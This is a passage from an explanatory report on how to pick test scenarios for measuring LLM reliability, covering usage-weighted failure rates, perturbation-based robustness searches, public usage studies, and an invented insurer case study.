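With an LLM, requests of the same kind also need to be about equally difficult. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) recommends dividing requests by features that predict difficulty, such as the type of task and the evidence available. HELM's scenarios or STELLAR's features could help the shop write its list, but it needs another source for the probabilities.

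### The weighted failure rate

Once the shop has a profile, it tests each kind of request separately and combines the results:

failure rate in use = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + pₙfₙ = Σ pᵢfᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that a request is of kind i, and fᵢ is the share of such requests on which the program fails. An ordinary benchmark average gives every kind the same weight, 1/n.

Suppose the shop is choosing between two programs that each answer customers and translate contract clauses for staff. The numbers in this table are invented.

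| Kind of request | Share of requests | Program A fails | Program B fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel tracking | 70% | 2% | 16% |
| Returns | 20% | 4% | 14% |
| Billing disputes | 8% | 14% | 6% |
| Contract translation | 2% | 20% | 4% |
| **Unweighted average** | | 10% | 10% |
| **Weighted by use** | | 3.7% | 14.6% |

The two programs have the same average, but program B would fail about four times as often as program A in this shop. At a company that mostly translated contracts, program A would fail more often.

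A model's overall accuracy can depend heavily on how the software is used. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. If nine out of ten requests resembled the easier set and the rest resembled the harder one, the weighted accuracy would be 87%. With those proportions reversed, it would be 59%. The evaluation comes from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), which had no usage data and simulated usage profiles by giving benchmark datasets different weights. Its results therefore don't show how reliable GPT-4o was for any actual group of users.

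### Failure rates from ordinary requests

Each fᵢ should be the failure rate on requests as customers write them, not the success rate of a search like BASFuzz.

Zhao distinguishes between testing to find faults and testing to estimate how often a program will fail in use. The number of faults in a program can be a poor guide to how often it fails. In a study of nine large IBM products, about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, only once in about 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

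Tests that concentrate on difficult inputs can still contribute to the estimate if the tester corrects for how the inputs were chosen. For example, if misspelled emails are five times as common in the test set as in the shop's traffic, each of them should count one fifth as much. This correction would be hard to apply to the inputs BASFuzz finds, because nobody knows how likely a customer is to write them. Weighting also cannot make up for kinds of request that the tester left out.

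Perturbations do belong in the calculation, in proportion to how often they occur. Within one kind of request,

fᵢ = Σ K(x | i) × r(x)

where K(x | i) is the probability that a customer who makes request i words it as x, and r(x) is the probability that the program fails on that wording. Suppose 80% of billing emails are clearly written, 15% contain typos and 5% mix in another problem, and the sorter fails on 1%, 5% and 20% of them respectively. Then fᵢ is 0.8 + 0.75 + 1.0 = 2.55%.

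The largest effect that a robustness study finds may matter little or a great deal in practice. Zhao cites a study in which the accuracy of Llama 2 13B varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. How many failures that would cause depends on how often people use the bad formats. If the shop tests a random sample of real emails, the sample already includes their natural variation, and adding more typos would give typos too much weight.

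### How far away is the nearest failure?

*Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2026) measures how much a developer can vary the description of a programming task before the model writes a program that behaves differently. The paper calls this measure "operational" because it concerns well-meaning users rather than attackers, and "micro" because it covers small changes to one input.

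For a task description t, they define two distances:

Δ(t) = the distance from t to the nearest version on which the model fails

∇(t) = the distance from t to the farthest "safe" version, meaning that the model succeeds on it and on every version closer to t

Micro operational robustness consists of two numbers, the average ∇ and the average Δ over the task descriptions. Both are needed because there are gaps between possible texts. If the model succeeds on every version up to a distance of 0.3 and fails on the next one, at 0.4, then ∇ is 0.3 and Δ is 0.4.

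To estimate these distances, the program replaces up to five words in a description, choosing each substitute from the five words with the most similar embeddings. It sorts the new versions by their distance from the original and tries them in that order until the model fails. If none causes a failure, it generates more. To decide whether two generated programs behave alike, it runs both on the same automatically generated test data.

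Paul and colleagues tested Gemini Pro 1.0, Codex, Llama 2 13B and Falcon 7B, all now several generations old, on 900 Java tasks. They conclude that, on average, a model starts to produce incorrect code when two or three words are replaced with close neighbours. All four models were less robust on complex tasks and on topics such as multi-threading than on simple work with arrays and strings.

The figure of two or three words depends on how the program measures distance. When it tried the versions with the fewest changed words first, the first failure came after an average of 1.1 to 1.4 replacements, depending on the model, so a single replacement was enough for most tasks. The measure of distance also affects comparisons between models. With a measure based on the language model RoBERTa, Gemini was significantly more robust than each of the other models, but most of the other measures showed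 no significant difference between Gemini and the rest.

The useful result here is the distance at which the search finds a failure. The adversarial success rate would be 100% by design, because the search continues until it finds one. The closest equivalent to this distance in BASFuzz is the change rate, but that leaves out the seeds on which the search failed, and BASFuzz doesn't try the smallest changes first.

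The new method needs fewer queries, about 14 or 15 per task compared with 148 to 286 for each failure that BASFuzz finds, but it may not be faster. Querying the model, generating test data and running the code take about 350 seconds per version, so a task could take well over an hour if the program repeats all three steps for every query.

Paul and colleagues prove that the method finds the true nearest failure if it tries every version up to that distance. It probably didn't do so in the experiments, because a 17-word description with five substitutes for each word has 85 versions with one replacement and 3,400 with two, and the program generated only 236 versions per task on average. The program may have missed closer failures, which would make the models look more robust than they were.

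Some versions are also unlike anything a developer would write, such as "Write a Java program to replace a specified protagonist while another character." The researchers deliberately kept ungrammatical and badly chosen words because people make mistakes, but few people would call a character in a string a protagonist. The tasks also came from a benchmark rather than from developers' requests. Even with better examples, a distance can't serve as fᵢ in the weighted formula without data on how often people use each wording and how often it fails.

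### What people ask chatbots to do

The shop can build a profile from its own traffic, but someone making a claim about LLMs in general needs to know what people use them for. The largest studies of this cover ChatGPT. OpenAI describes an analysis of 1.5 million conversations in *How people are using ChatGPT*. The resulting paper, *How People Use ChatGPT* by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, found that practical guidance (which includes tutoring and how-to advice), seeking information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of the conversations.

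The table compares some reported usage shares with the six datasets in BASFuzz. The percentages have different bases, so they don't add up to 100. The figures for guidance and information come from *What ChatGPT Users Want*, and the figures for writing and programming come from National Review.

| Kind of use | Reported share of ChatGPT messages | BASFuzz datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 28.8% of non-work messages | None |
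| Seeking information | 24.4% of non-work messages | None |
| Writing, including editing and translation | 40% of work messages | Three, all translation |
| Programming | 4.2% of all messages | None |
| Classification | No main category of its own | Three |

By July 2025, about 73% of ChatGPT messages were unrelated to work. More than half of non-work messages ask for advice or information, but BASFuzz has no dataset for either. Translation is a better-supported choice, since about two thirds of writing requests ask ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change text the user supplies. But translation is only one of those tasks, and averaging the six BASFuzz datasets equally would give it half the weight.

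The right weights also depend on who the users are. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that translation between Urdu and English was the largest group of conversations in Pakistan, at 7.2%. BASFuzz doesn't include Urdu or any translation out of English. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which uses a public collection of conversations called WildChat, found that 33% were about writing and only 15% about practical guidance.

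Classification may be common even though it hardly appears in these figures, because chat logs record what people type into a chatbot, not the requests that a program like the shop's email sorter sends to the model automatically. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) covers only consumer plans, excluding enterprise and education products and Codex, the company's coding tool. Sorting 1.5 million conversations by topic was itself a large classification job that wouldn't appear in a log of users' chats.

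Anthropic's Economic Index covers both business and consumer use of its models, so it should be more informative about software built on LLMs, but the shop still couldn't get its own scenario probabilities from it. Public usage studies are more useful for deciding which tasks a general benchmark should include. Advice is the most obvious task missing from BASFuzz.

### When the profile is uncertain

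A new product has no logs, but Musa says in StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* that before approving a product, a company has usually estimated how much customers will use each function. Similar products can also provide data, and if neither source is available, the team can make a reasonable guess. He argues that a profile with errors is much better than none.

That is easier to accept when the errors wouldn't change the decision, and the shop can check whether they would. In the example above, program A has the lower failure rate in use as long as parcel tracking and returns together make up at least 62% of requests, no matter how the other requests are divided. The shop estimated 90%, which could be much too high without changing the correct choice. Its estimate of the failure rate would be less reliable than its choice of program.

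With a short log, *More Agents, More Reliable?* uses a range for each probability instead of a single value. Its method, the imprecise Dirichlet model, gives

mᵢ / (M + s) ≤ pᵢ ≤ (mᵢ + s) / (M + s)

where mᵢ of the M logged requests are of kind i, and s sets how much weight to give to assumptions made before seeing the log. With s = 2, four billing disputes among 50 requests give a range of 7.7% to 11.5%. With 400 among 5,000, it narrows to between 8.00% and 8.04%. This range covers only the effect of the starting assumptions. Ordinary sampling error adds about 4 percentage points of uncertainty with 50 requests and 0.4 with 5,000.

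Use also changes over time, and new services or habits can make an old reliability figure wrong. Wohlin's *Re-Certification of Software Reliability without Re-Testing* addresses this problem for conventional software. With the weighted formula, a team can often keep its fᵢ and update only the pᵢ. If contract translation rose from 2% to 20% of the shop's requests and parcel tracking fell to 52%, program A's failure rate would rise from 3.7% to 7.0%, and the shop could calculate this without running another test.

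That works only if the program and the requests within each kind stay the same. A new feature needs new tests. For example, OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that the share of messages about images and other media rose to 7.8% after the release of ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026. An update to the model can change every fᵢ, even if customers behave as before.

Privacy is less of an obstacle for the shop than for outside researchers. To estimate the probabilities, the shop needs only a count of each kind of request, and Musa and Williams suggest building a counter into the program. The shop could publish the totals without any emails. Testing the program on real wording is harder, because someone has to keep some of the emails or write realistic substitutes.

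### Rare requests and serious failures

A usage profile can make a dangerous request look unimportant because the request is rare. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) stresses that a description of use must include infrequent and exceptional cases as well as common ones. But listing these cases isn't enough if the weighting formula gives them almost no weight.

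One solution is to include the severity of each failure:

expected cost per request = Σ pᵢfᵢcᵢ

where cᵢ is the average cost of a failure on request i. The next table adds invented costs to the earlier example and gives the results for 1,000 requests.

| Kind of request | Cost per failure | Program A: failures | Program A: cost | Program B: failures | Program B: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel tracking | £2 | 14 | £28 | 112 | £224 |
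| Returns | £5 | 8 | £40 | 28 | £140 |
| Billing disputes | £20 | 11.2 | £224 | 4.8 | £96 |
| Contract translation | £2,000 | 4 | £8,000 | 0.8 | £1,600 |
| **Total** | | 37.2 | £8,292 | 145.6 | £2,060 |

Program A fails about a quarter as often as program B but costs the shop four times as much. The £2,000 cost of a mistranslated clause is a guess, but program B remains cheaper as long as that cost is more than about £53. The shop could do better still by using program A for parcels and returns and program B for the rest.

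Rare requests also need more tests than their share of the traffic would give them. If the shop divided 1,000 tests according to the profile, only 20 would be contract translations. Program B fails on 4% of those, so the shop would have a 44% chance of seeing no failures. The shop could run 500 translation tests instead and still give the result a weight of 2% in the formula.

Musa and Williams make a similar adjustment for the call-forwarding service. Recovery from a hardware failure is so rare that it would get none of the 500 tests, but the engineers want it to be 4,000 times as reliable as the system overall. They multiply its share of the tests by 4,000, which gives it two tests. That might reveal that recovery doesn't work at all, but it is far too few to show that recovery meets such a strict target.

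A program can have an acceptable average cost and still make failures that the shop should never accept, such as revealing one customer's account details to another. For a billing assistant, Zhao suggests a separate limit on severe failures, including privacy breaches and materially wrong advice. In his invented example, the estimated rate of severe failures is 1.8%, below the limit of 2.5%, but the evidence isn't good enough to accept the program because the upper 95% confidence bound is 2.9%. A stricter limit takes many more tests. To show with 95% confidence that severe failures affect fewer than one conversation in 1,000, the shop would need about 3,000 independent, representative tests with no severe failures.

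## The methods of selection compared, with a worked example

The studies above chose their test scenarios in six ways, from taking familiar datasets to counting what customers ask for. Each needs different materials and supports a different claim.

| Way of choosing | What it needs | Claim it can support | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar datasets (RITFIS, ABFS) | Public texts with labels, and earlier results to compare with | One testing method finds more failures than another on texts like these | The texts are too alike, and models may have trained on them |
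| A pair of task types (BASFuzz) | An oracle for each type | A testing method works on both labels and free text | One task stands for a whole type, and the two failure rates aren't comparable |
| Relations across tasks (LLMORPH) | Unlabelled texts, and rules for how answers should relate | A model treats equivalent inputs differently | Faulty alterations cause false alarms, and consistent errors go unnoticed |
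| A stated scenario list (HELM) | A list of tasks, domains and languages, and money to run many datasets | Results differ between the named scenarios in a known way | The list reflects what researchers already study |
| Application features (STELLAR) | A working application, and people who know its users | Certain kinds of request make this application fail | Generated requests differ from real ones, and other products fail differently |
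| Frequency of use (operational profile) | Logs or estimates, and a failure rate for each kind of request | This program will fail on a certain share of requests | Rare but serious failures get little weight |

A team can combine these methods. It might list its scenarios as HELM does, set their proportions from its logs, and use metamorphic relations where it has no correct answers to compare against.

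### Comparability against realism

Most of these studies favoured tasks that a computer can score. HELM didn't measure robustness for summarisation, and the LLMORPH experiments kept to short answers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the EU), warns that automatic scoring encourages evaluators to favour whatever is easy to score. It recommends checking automatic scores against human judgments on a representative sample.

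The main conflict is between comparability and realism. As with the BMW assistant, the private data and software that make a test realistic also stop other researchers from repeating it.

The Network's guidance resolves part of this conflict by separating how testers obtain answers from how they score them. Testers should always score every model the same way. Whether they should also use the same prompt depends on what they want to find out, because they learn little about what a model could do from a prompt that suits it badly. A company choosing between finished programs should therefore let each program keep its own prompt, but give them all the same emails and scoring rules.

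### Eight criteria for choosing scenarios

1. The scenarios should match the software's functions. A test can't find failures in something it never asks the software to do.
2. They should include closed and open answers if the software produces both. Labels give more reliable failure counts, but only free text can leave out a deadline or promise a refund that nobody approved.
3. They should vary in domain, language and length, preferably one at a time, to avoid mixing up their effects as BASFuzz did with language and task.
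4. Each scenario needs a trustworthy oracle. If half of the reported failures are false alarms, a difference between two systems may come from the scoring.
5. The software should do well on the unaltered inputs. If it already gets many of them wrong, it needs fixing before a robustness test, and the few remaining seeds will mostly be easy ones.
6. The results should be able to tell systems apart. A dataset on which every candidate gets the same score can't help anyone choose between them.
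7. The risk of contamination should be low. Recent private texts are the safest, since models are unlikely to have trained on them.
8. The cost should leave room for other scenarios. As the variance formula showed, another dataset usually adds more information than extra items from the same one.

These criteria can conflict. Private emails have a low risk of contamination but need new labels, which makes them expensive. Open answers are realistic, but the test oracles for them are less reliable.

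### Which datasets tell systems apart

The BASFuzz results show how much datasets differ on the sixth criterion. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates Xiao and colleagues reported for their search across the five models.

| Dataset | Most robust model | Least robust model | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | Mistral-7B, 73.0% | Yi-1.5-34B, 78.2% | 5.2 |
| German translation | Phi-4, 72.7% | Llama-3-70B, 90.3% | 17.7 |
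| MR | Mistral-7B, 69.1% | Phi-4, 89.2% | 20.1 |
| Russian translation | Yi-1.5-34B, 65.9% | Llama-3-70B, 89.1% | 23.2 |
| Czech translation | Phi-4, 64.6% | InternLM2.5-20B, 88.6% | 24.0 |
| Financial Phrasebank | Llama-3-70B, 65.2% | Phi-4, 91.1% | 26.0 |

In a single run with 1,000 seeds per model, two success rates near 75% must differ by about 3.8 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Only two of the ten pairs of models differ by that much on AG's News, but all ten do on Financial Phrasebank. A tester choosing a model could have left out AG's News and lost little information.

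A wide gap doesn't prove that a dataset is good. Some of the gap on Financial Phrasebank may come from its disputed labels.

*Benchmark^2* proposes a single score for this property: the standard deviation of the models' scores divided by their mean, multiplied by the square root of the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than two points. A result above 0.4 counts as good and one below 0.2 as minimal. This works badly for failure rates because it depends on the mean. Financial Phrasebank gets about 0.13 if we count the seeds on which the search succeeded, but about 0.45 if we count those on which it didn't. The gaps between the models are the same in both cases, so looking at the gaps directly is safer.

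Individual items can be uninformative too. If k of 12 models answer an item correctly, the item separates k × (12 − k) of the 66 possible pairs. An even split separates 36 pairs, while an item that only one model gets wrong separates 11. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies this to 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. All 12 models got 143 of the questions right and another five wrong, so 36.5% of the benchmark separated no pairs.

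The number of items in a test limits how small a difference it can detect between systems. According to *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), a test with 100 items per system can reliably detect only differences of about 17 percentage points or more. The paper advises organisations to decide how small a difference they need to detect before they start.

It also helps to set in advance the rule for dropping datasets. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), for example, left out four of its 56 benchmarks because the normalised gap between the best and median models was below 0.05. Without a stated rule, a tester could drop the datasets on which a favoured system does badly.

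### Test sets from an organisation's own work

Atlassian, a software company, built a benchmark from its own documents, customer feedback, search queries and conversations with its AI assistant. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise Large Language Model Evaluation Benchmark*, describe the selection:

1. They listed 14 tasks that are common in the company, including sentiment analysis, summarisation and answering questions.
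2. They collected raw text for each task, leaving out user-generated content.
3. They removed duplicates and errors.
4. They had GPT-4o label the examples for ten of the tasks.
5. They had an LLM judge assess the labels, and experts reviewed a subset of those that received low confidence scores.

They also tried different sample sizes and found that about 600 examples per task gave stable results. The paper gives a total of about 9,700 examples, but the sizes it lists add up to 9,261.

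The list of tasks is a good starting point for any company, but two later steps would cause problems in a robustness test. The cleaning included grammar checks, which can remove the mistakes that the test should include. And if GPT-4o makes a labelling mistake that the judge doesn't flag, no expert will see it.

*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company that matched part of its test set to its traffic. About 12% of the requests to its internal LLM platform let the model use tools, such as search. The developers sampled these requests so that the test had the same mix of subjects, numbers of tools, stages of conversation and numbers of steps. They dropped roughly 28% of the sampled examples, because annotators couldn't agree on the acceptable answers or because the answer was entirely free text. This made the scoring more reliable, but the remaining examples no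 longer matched the traffic exactly. The company tests the quality of free text separately.

Filtering can also make public benchmarks more useful. In *OmniStepBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reduced 22 benchmarks for AI agents to 233 tasks with three filters. They removed tasks without a reliable scoring method and tasks that were too easy, including single-step tasks that the model Qwen3.5-27B solved in all three attempts. They then chose from the remaining tasks by hand to balance the categories.

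The difficulty filter helps tell strong models apart, but it makes the scores a poor estimate of how often agents fail in ordinary use, where many requests are easy. It may also disadvantage Qwen3.5-27B, since that model was one of the 42 tested.

Liu and colleagues report results separately for six kinds of work, and the models' ranking changes between them. On single-step tasks involving images or other media, GPT-5.5 scored 90.0% and GPT-6 Astra 70.0%. On multi-step tasks of this sort, GPT-5.5 scored 75.0% and GPT-6 Astra 94.2%. Each kind has only 39 tasks on average, so smaller differences may be due to chance.

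### An insurer's email program

Suppose an insurer wants a program to handle customers' emails in German and English. The program sends each email to one of eight departments, finds the policy number and drafts a reply for an employee to check. These three functions in two languages make six scenarios.

The insurer is choosing between three systems, A, B and C, each with its own model and prompt. It should test these complete systems rather than rely on a general ranking of models.

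| Function | Public data | Company sample | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the email | Bank customers' questions in English, and voice-assistant requests in both languages | 600 emails in each language | The department that two employees agreed on |
| Find the policy number | None | The same emails | An exact match |
| Draft a reply | Customer complaints | 200 of the emails in each language | A checklist of required and forbidden content |

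The bank questions are the ones HELM used. The voice-assistant requests come from MASSIVE, a public dataset in which translators put the same requests into about 50 languages. Because the requests are the same in German and English, a difference in results is more likely to come from the language than from the task.

To test replies, the insurer could use cases from ServiceBench, a benchmark of customer complaints. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) describes how the benchmark's developers selected them from an initial 14,373. LLM judges scored each case from 1 to 5 on coherence, plausibility, specificity and fit with its category, and about 87% scored at least 4 on all four criteria. The developers then chose 2,500 by hand and edited them. These cases are probably tidier than the emails an insurer receives, because filtering for coherence removes confused ones.

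The insurer's own mix of requests has to come from the company sample, because no public dataset can supply it. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), for example, presents a benchmark of 507 business cases that reviewers checked one by one, and says that the benchmark doesn't reproduce any particular company's requests.

The insurer should draw its emails at random from a whole year, because many German drivers switch motor insurers in November and storm damage is seasonal. If only a tenth of the emails are in English, a random sample of 1,200 would contain about 120 of them. Drawing 600 in each language gives enough of both, and the insurer can later use the weighted failure rate to account for the true proportions. It should replace names and policy numbers with invented ones but keep the spelling mistakes.

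The altered versions should contain changes that customers make themselves, such as typos, different wording, or "Kuendigung" for "Kündigung" (cancellation). Replacing words with synonyms automatically is risky because a program might replace "kündigen" (to cancel a policy) with "widerrufen" (to withdraw from a new one). The two have different legal effects, so a system that changed its answer could well be right.

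The checklist for a reply might require the correct claim number and deadline and forbid any promise of payment. Some emails will leave out information the insurer needs. The developers of the 507 business cases revised or excluded such requests, but the insurer should keep them and count a reply as correct if it asks for the missing information.

### The pilot

Before paying for the full test, the insurer tries 100 items from each set on all three systems. It sends every email twice without changes, to see how much the answers vary when the input stays the same, and then sends the altered versions. Employees check a random sample of the reported failures. The table gives invented results for five of the sets. The failure rates cover only emails that the system handled correctly before any change.

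| Test set | Correct before changes, average | A fails | B fails | C fails | Reported failures that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-assistant requests | 97% | 2% | 3% | 2% | 90% |
| Bank questions | 88% | 9% | 14% | 25% | 85% |
| Company emails, sorting, German | 90% | 10% | 13% | 18% | 88% |
| Company emails, sorting, English | 92% | 9% | 10% | 9% | 86% |
| Company emails, replies, German | 81% | 30% | 34% | 33% | 45% |

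The insurer can drop the voice-assistant requests. All three systems do almost equally well on them, and the insurer doesn't receive such requests anyway.

The English emails don't help rank the systems either, but the insurer should keep them because it needs them to estimate how often its English-speaking customers will get a wrong result.

More than half of the failures the oracle reported in the German replies were false alarms, so the insurer should rewrite the checklist and repeat this part of the pilot. Correcting the final rate for false alarms would help, but it wouldn't reliably show which system was better if the scoring favours one system's style.

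The pilot shouldn't be used to pick the winner. On the German emails, C's failure rate is eight percentage points higher than A's, but with about 90 emails each, that difference could still be chance. With 600 emails, a gap of that size would be clear.

### Holding scenarios back

Developers usually adjust a prompt until it does well on the test emails. To see whether it also works on new ones, they need emails that they did not use while adjusting it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% of the items for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for the final result. The percentages are only a rule of thumb, since the number of items in each part matters more.

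That split shows whether results carry over to new emails of the same kind. The insurer has to hold back a whole scenario to learn whether they carry over to a new kind of email.

The BASFuzz results show why it matters what a tester holds back. If a tester chose Phi-4 for its Czech and Russian results, testing it on held-back German data would confirm the choice, but testing it on held-back classification data would reveal its weakness at that task.

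The insurer expects to add new products, so it holds back all emails about travel insurance. It makes that decision before seeing any results and doesn't let the developers use those emails. After the pilot it has ruled out C, and the full test gives these invented failure rates:

| Scenario | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting, German | 8% | 13% |
| Sorting, English | 9% | 10% |
| Replies, German | 14% | 15% |
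| Replies, English | 22% | 13% |
| **Average of these four** | 13% | 13% |
| Held back: sorting travel insurance emails, German | 22% | 14% |

The systems look equally good on average, but the separate results show that A is better at sorting German emails and B at writing English replies. B also handles the unfamiliar product almost as well as the familiar ones, while A fails nearly three times as often. A's prompt may depend too much on the products its developers tested.

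If most emails are in German and the products stay the same, the insurer could reasonably choose A for sorting. If it plans to add products soon, B looks safer, although the result on one held-back product is weak evidence of how B would handle the next. The insurer can use the travel emails as a fresh test only once, so if its developers change A's prompt after seeing this result, they will need to hold back another product to check the new version.

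The test also needs new emails from time to time. *Coding Agents Have Converged* points out that private benchmarks, like public ones, eventually become so easy that they no longer separate the best systems.

### What authors have to justify

An insurer that doubts a result can check its own emails, but readers of a research paper depend on what its authors report. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) sets out what researchers should report. The group of 22 researchers has revised the guidelines several times, most recently in June 2026.

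Authors must explain in the paper why each benchmark and metric suits their study, and discuss how reliable and valid it is. They must not justify a metric only by citing its use in earlier work. Anyone who creates or releases a benchmark must disclose where the data came from and when they collected it.

Other points are recommendations. Authors should:

- define what they want to measure and explain how they sampled the test items
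- discuss how far the results generalise if they took whatever data were easy to get
- repeat the experiments and justify the number of repetitions
- sort the failures into categories, to check whether they come from the ability under test or from something else, such as the required output format
- keep some items of a new benchmark private

BASFuzz appeared at about the same time as the first version of the guidelines, so it could hardly have followed them. It already does several of these things, such as repeating each experiment, but it justifies its BLEU threshold only by citing common practice in earlier research. The guidelines would also require an explanation of why a score below that threshold indicates a bad translation.

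The guidelines leave the choice of benchmarks to the authors, and a well-explained choice can still be a poor one. Bean and colleagues, who reviewed 445 benchmarks, go a little further and recommend new datasets over reused ones. The extra work of making a new dataset is often worthwhile for a company, because it needs labels for its own emails anyway. Researchers who compare testing methods have a better reason to reuse old datasets, as long as they also include at least one that earlier studies haven't used.
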